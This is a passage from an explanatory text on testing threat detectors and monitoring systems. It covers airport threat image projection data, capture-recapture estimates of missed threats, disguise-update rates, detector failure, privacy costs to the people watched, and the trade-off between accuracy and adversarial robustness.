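Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected images were also more likely to find real items. A projected-image score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test.

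Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Results from projected images therefore show which screeners are better but overstate how many real items they would find. Some of the images look artificial, and screeners see the same ones repeatedly. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images.

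High scores also made the screeners harder to compare. The researchers wanted at least 70 per cent of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. Reaching that level took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended large samples and an image set representative of the items screeners need to find.

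The difficulty of the tests matters even more. The odds of finding the item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest, so an airport could improve its results by choosing easier tests. Timing matters too. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, so tests held only at quiet times would not reveal some misses.

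The airport's data did not include a usable false-positive rate, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as too much liquid. Software that shows prepared images of entire bags can measure this rate by including images of bags without a threat.

Planting threats is also a way to test automatic detectors. A detector that finds all 100 planted threats could still miss as many as about 3 per cent of threats of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. The result doesn't show how well it would find other kinds, so a monitor also needs tests on disguises withheld from training and on threats that appeared after training.

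### Estimating unseen threats from two detectors

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many real threats a monitor missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one detector finds 60 confirmed threats, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60, or half. If the two detectors work independently, the second should also have found half of all threats, so its 50 finds imply a total of

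$$N\approx\frac{60\times 50}{30}=100$$

One detector found 60 threats and the other found 50, including 30 that both found. Together they found 80 of an estimated 100 threats, so about 20 remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone typically shifts the estimated total by about 8.

The independence assumption usually fails when threats hide, because a good disguise tends to work against both detectors. Suppose each detector has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of 100 clumsy threats and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 100 hidden ones.

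| | Clumsy threats | Hidden threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the first detector | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by the second detector | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 19 | 115 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125 threats. This implies that the detectors missed about 10, when they actually missed 85. The overlap is large because both detectors find the same easy cases, and a larger overlap produces a lower estimate of how many threats were missed. If a disguise defeats both detectors every time, the threats that use it do not affect the estimate.

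The estimate can also be too high. Two detectors that specialise in different kinds of threat have little overlap, even if together they miss almost nothing. False alarms that nobody has checked also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen one detector's list without adding to the overlap.

A monitor can measure the dependence by planting threats and comparing how often both detectors find them with how often they would if they were independent. This works only for disguises the monitor can plant. It can also pair its detector with a very different source, such as tips from outsiders like the one that exposed the radio operation in Bangui. Outsiders may notice things that never appear in the monitor's data.

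### Update speed and the cost of a disguise

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of threats with known disguises and 30 per cent of those with a new one. The adversary changes disguise every $T$ days, and the monitor takes $U$ days to catch up. If $U$ is less than $T$, the average detection rate is

$$90\%-60\%\times\frac{U}{T}$$

If an adversary changes disguise every 60 days, a monitor that takes 15 days to catch up has an average detection rate of 75 per cent, and one that takes 45 days averages 45 per cent. A monitor that takes 60 days or more stays at 30 per cent, however well each update works.

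$U$ should run from the first use of the disguise, not from its discovery. Retraining may take an afternoon, but the median espionage case in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 122 days. To measure the whole delay, testers can introduce a new disguise without warning and record when the detector in use starts to catch it. They must not reveal the disguise during the test, since a real adversary would keep it secret.

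A monitor that retrains every night on unreviewed data can adapt quickly, but it also gives attackers a nightly chance to poison that data. Hoffman describes the same dilemma for antivirus software, where careful supervision makes a model safer but slows its adaptation to new malware.

A monitor can also measure how much more time or money an adversary needs to do the same harm with a disguise than without one. In the earlier example, hiding GPU training among other work made the training take about seven times as long, whereas irregular timing did not slow Luo's program at all. The relevant figure is the least extra time or money that a working disguise requires, because an adversary has no reason to choose a more demanding one.

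Hardening may hinder some attackers more than others. In the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, it tripled the average number of queries a white-box attack needed, from about 7 to 21, but raised the number for a black-box attack only from 63 to 72. Testers can also miss an easier disguise, so the effort they measure is an upper limit on what an adversary needs. They need to repeat the measurement as attackers' tools improve.

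### When the detector fails

When a detector raises no alarms all day, it may be broken or there may have been no threats. Planted cases also help tell these apart, because if none of the day's planted threats raises an alarm, something is wrong with the system.

Operators also have to decide in advance what happens when the detector stops working or cannot keep up. A company that makes DNA can hold its orders until someone checks them by hand. A hospital cannot stop all its network traffic, so it may have to let traffic through and restrict access to its most important machines.

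Hoffman expects that machine learning will never be foolproof and recommends several different systems, including safeguards that don't use machine learning. A second model trained for the same task is a weak backup, because an input that fools one model often fools others. In an exercise, testers can disable the main detector without telling its operators, then record how long the operators take to notice and how much simulated damage an intruder does in the meantime. This tests sudden failure better than gradual decline, which the operators may mistake for a drop in the number of threats.

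### Costs to the people watched

A monitor that treats hiding as suspicious will flag many people who have good reasons to hide. Fishing captains switch off their transponders to avoid pirates, and journalists may conceal their internet connections to protect sources.

A low overall false-positive rate can obscure a much higher rate among people who use privacy tools. Suppose 1 per cent of a service's million users rely on such tools, and a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 500 innocent users of privacy tools and 990 other innocent people. The overall rate is only about 0.15 per cent, but a third of the people wrongly flagged belong to the 1 per cent who use privacy tools.

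The operators of a monitoring system should report false-positive rates separately for groups whose ordinary behaviour resembles concealment. They should also follow a sample of wrongly flagged people to find out how long it took these people to clear their names and what they lost in the meantime. But reporting by group requires operators to learn who belongs to each group, which people who use privacy tools may not want to reveal.

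Verification programmes such as Anthropic's have the same drawback because they require defenders to identify themselves. Someone with a legitimate need for anonymity has to give it up or be treated as a suspect.

Better detection often requires more personal data. Keeping records longer helps expose slow intrusions but also increases what a thief could steal from the monitor. The detector can also leak personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that people who can query a model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, and sometimes reconstruct part of it. Testers can try both attacks on the finished detector. Operators who want more data should show how many additional threats it would reveal, so that others can judge whether the gain justifies the loss of privacy.

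### Ordinary accuracy against robustness

Hardening a detector against concealment can make it worse at ordinary cases. Hoffman's example is a detector that looks for malware communicating with its operators. Training it on disguised traffic may make it worse at recognising undisguised traffic, because it learns to ignore useful patterns that attackers can fake.

Eykholt and colleagues measured the effect on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They made the model harder to fool by training it on altered images with the correct labels.

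| Images tested | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Accuracy of the hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.07% | 82.60% |
| Altered by a black-box attack | 42.67% | 81.32% |
| Altered by a white-box attack | 2.25% | 51.59% |

Hardening made the model far more accurate on altered images but raised its error rate on unaltered ones from about 7 to 17 per cent. If all errors matter equally, the hardened model is better only when white-box attackers alter more than about 17.5 per cent of the images.

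Attacks are much rarer than that in most monitoring, but a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. The earlier network has a million events a day, 10 of them from attacks. Suppose hardening raises the detection rate for disguised attacks from 10 to 60 per cent. Suppose it also raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent, the same 2.5-fold increase as in the error rate on unaltered images. The monitor then catches five more attack events a day but raises 1,500 more false alarms. At $20 per alarm, each additional attack event costs $6,000 to find.

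Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and robustness inherent, but newer evidence from threat detection is more mixed. In Tian and Rizoiu's 2026 study, hardening helped the detector find far more of the Russian military intelligence accounts at the same false-positive rate, probably because the simulated opponents added variety that the archived campaigns lacked. Hardening is more likely to reduce ordinary accuracy when the original training data represent the cases the detector will be used on, as they did for the photographs.

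Testers can measure how hardening a monitoring system affects its detection of undisguised threats by comparing detection rates before and after, with the threshold set each time to give the same false-positive rate on current harmless activity.
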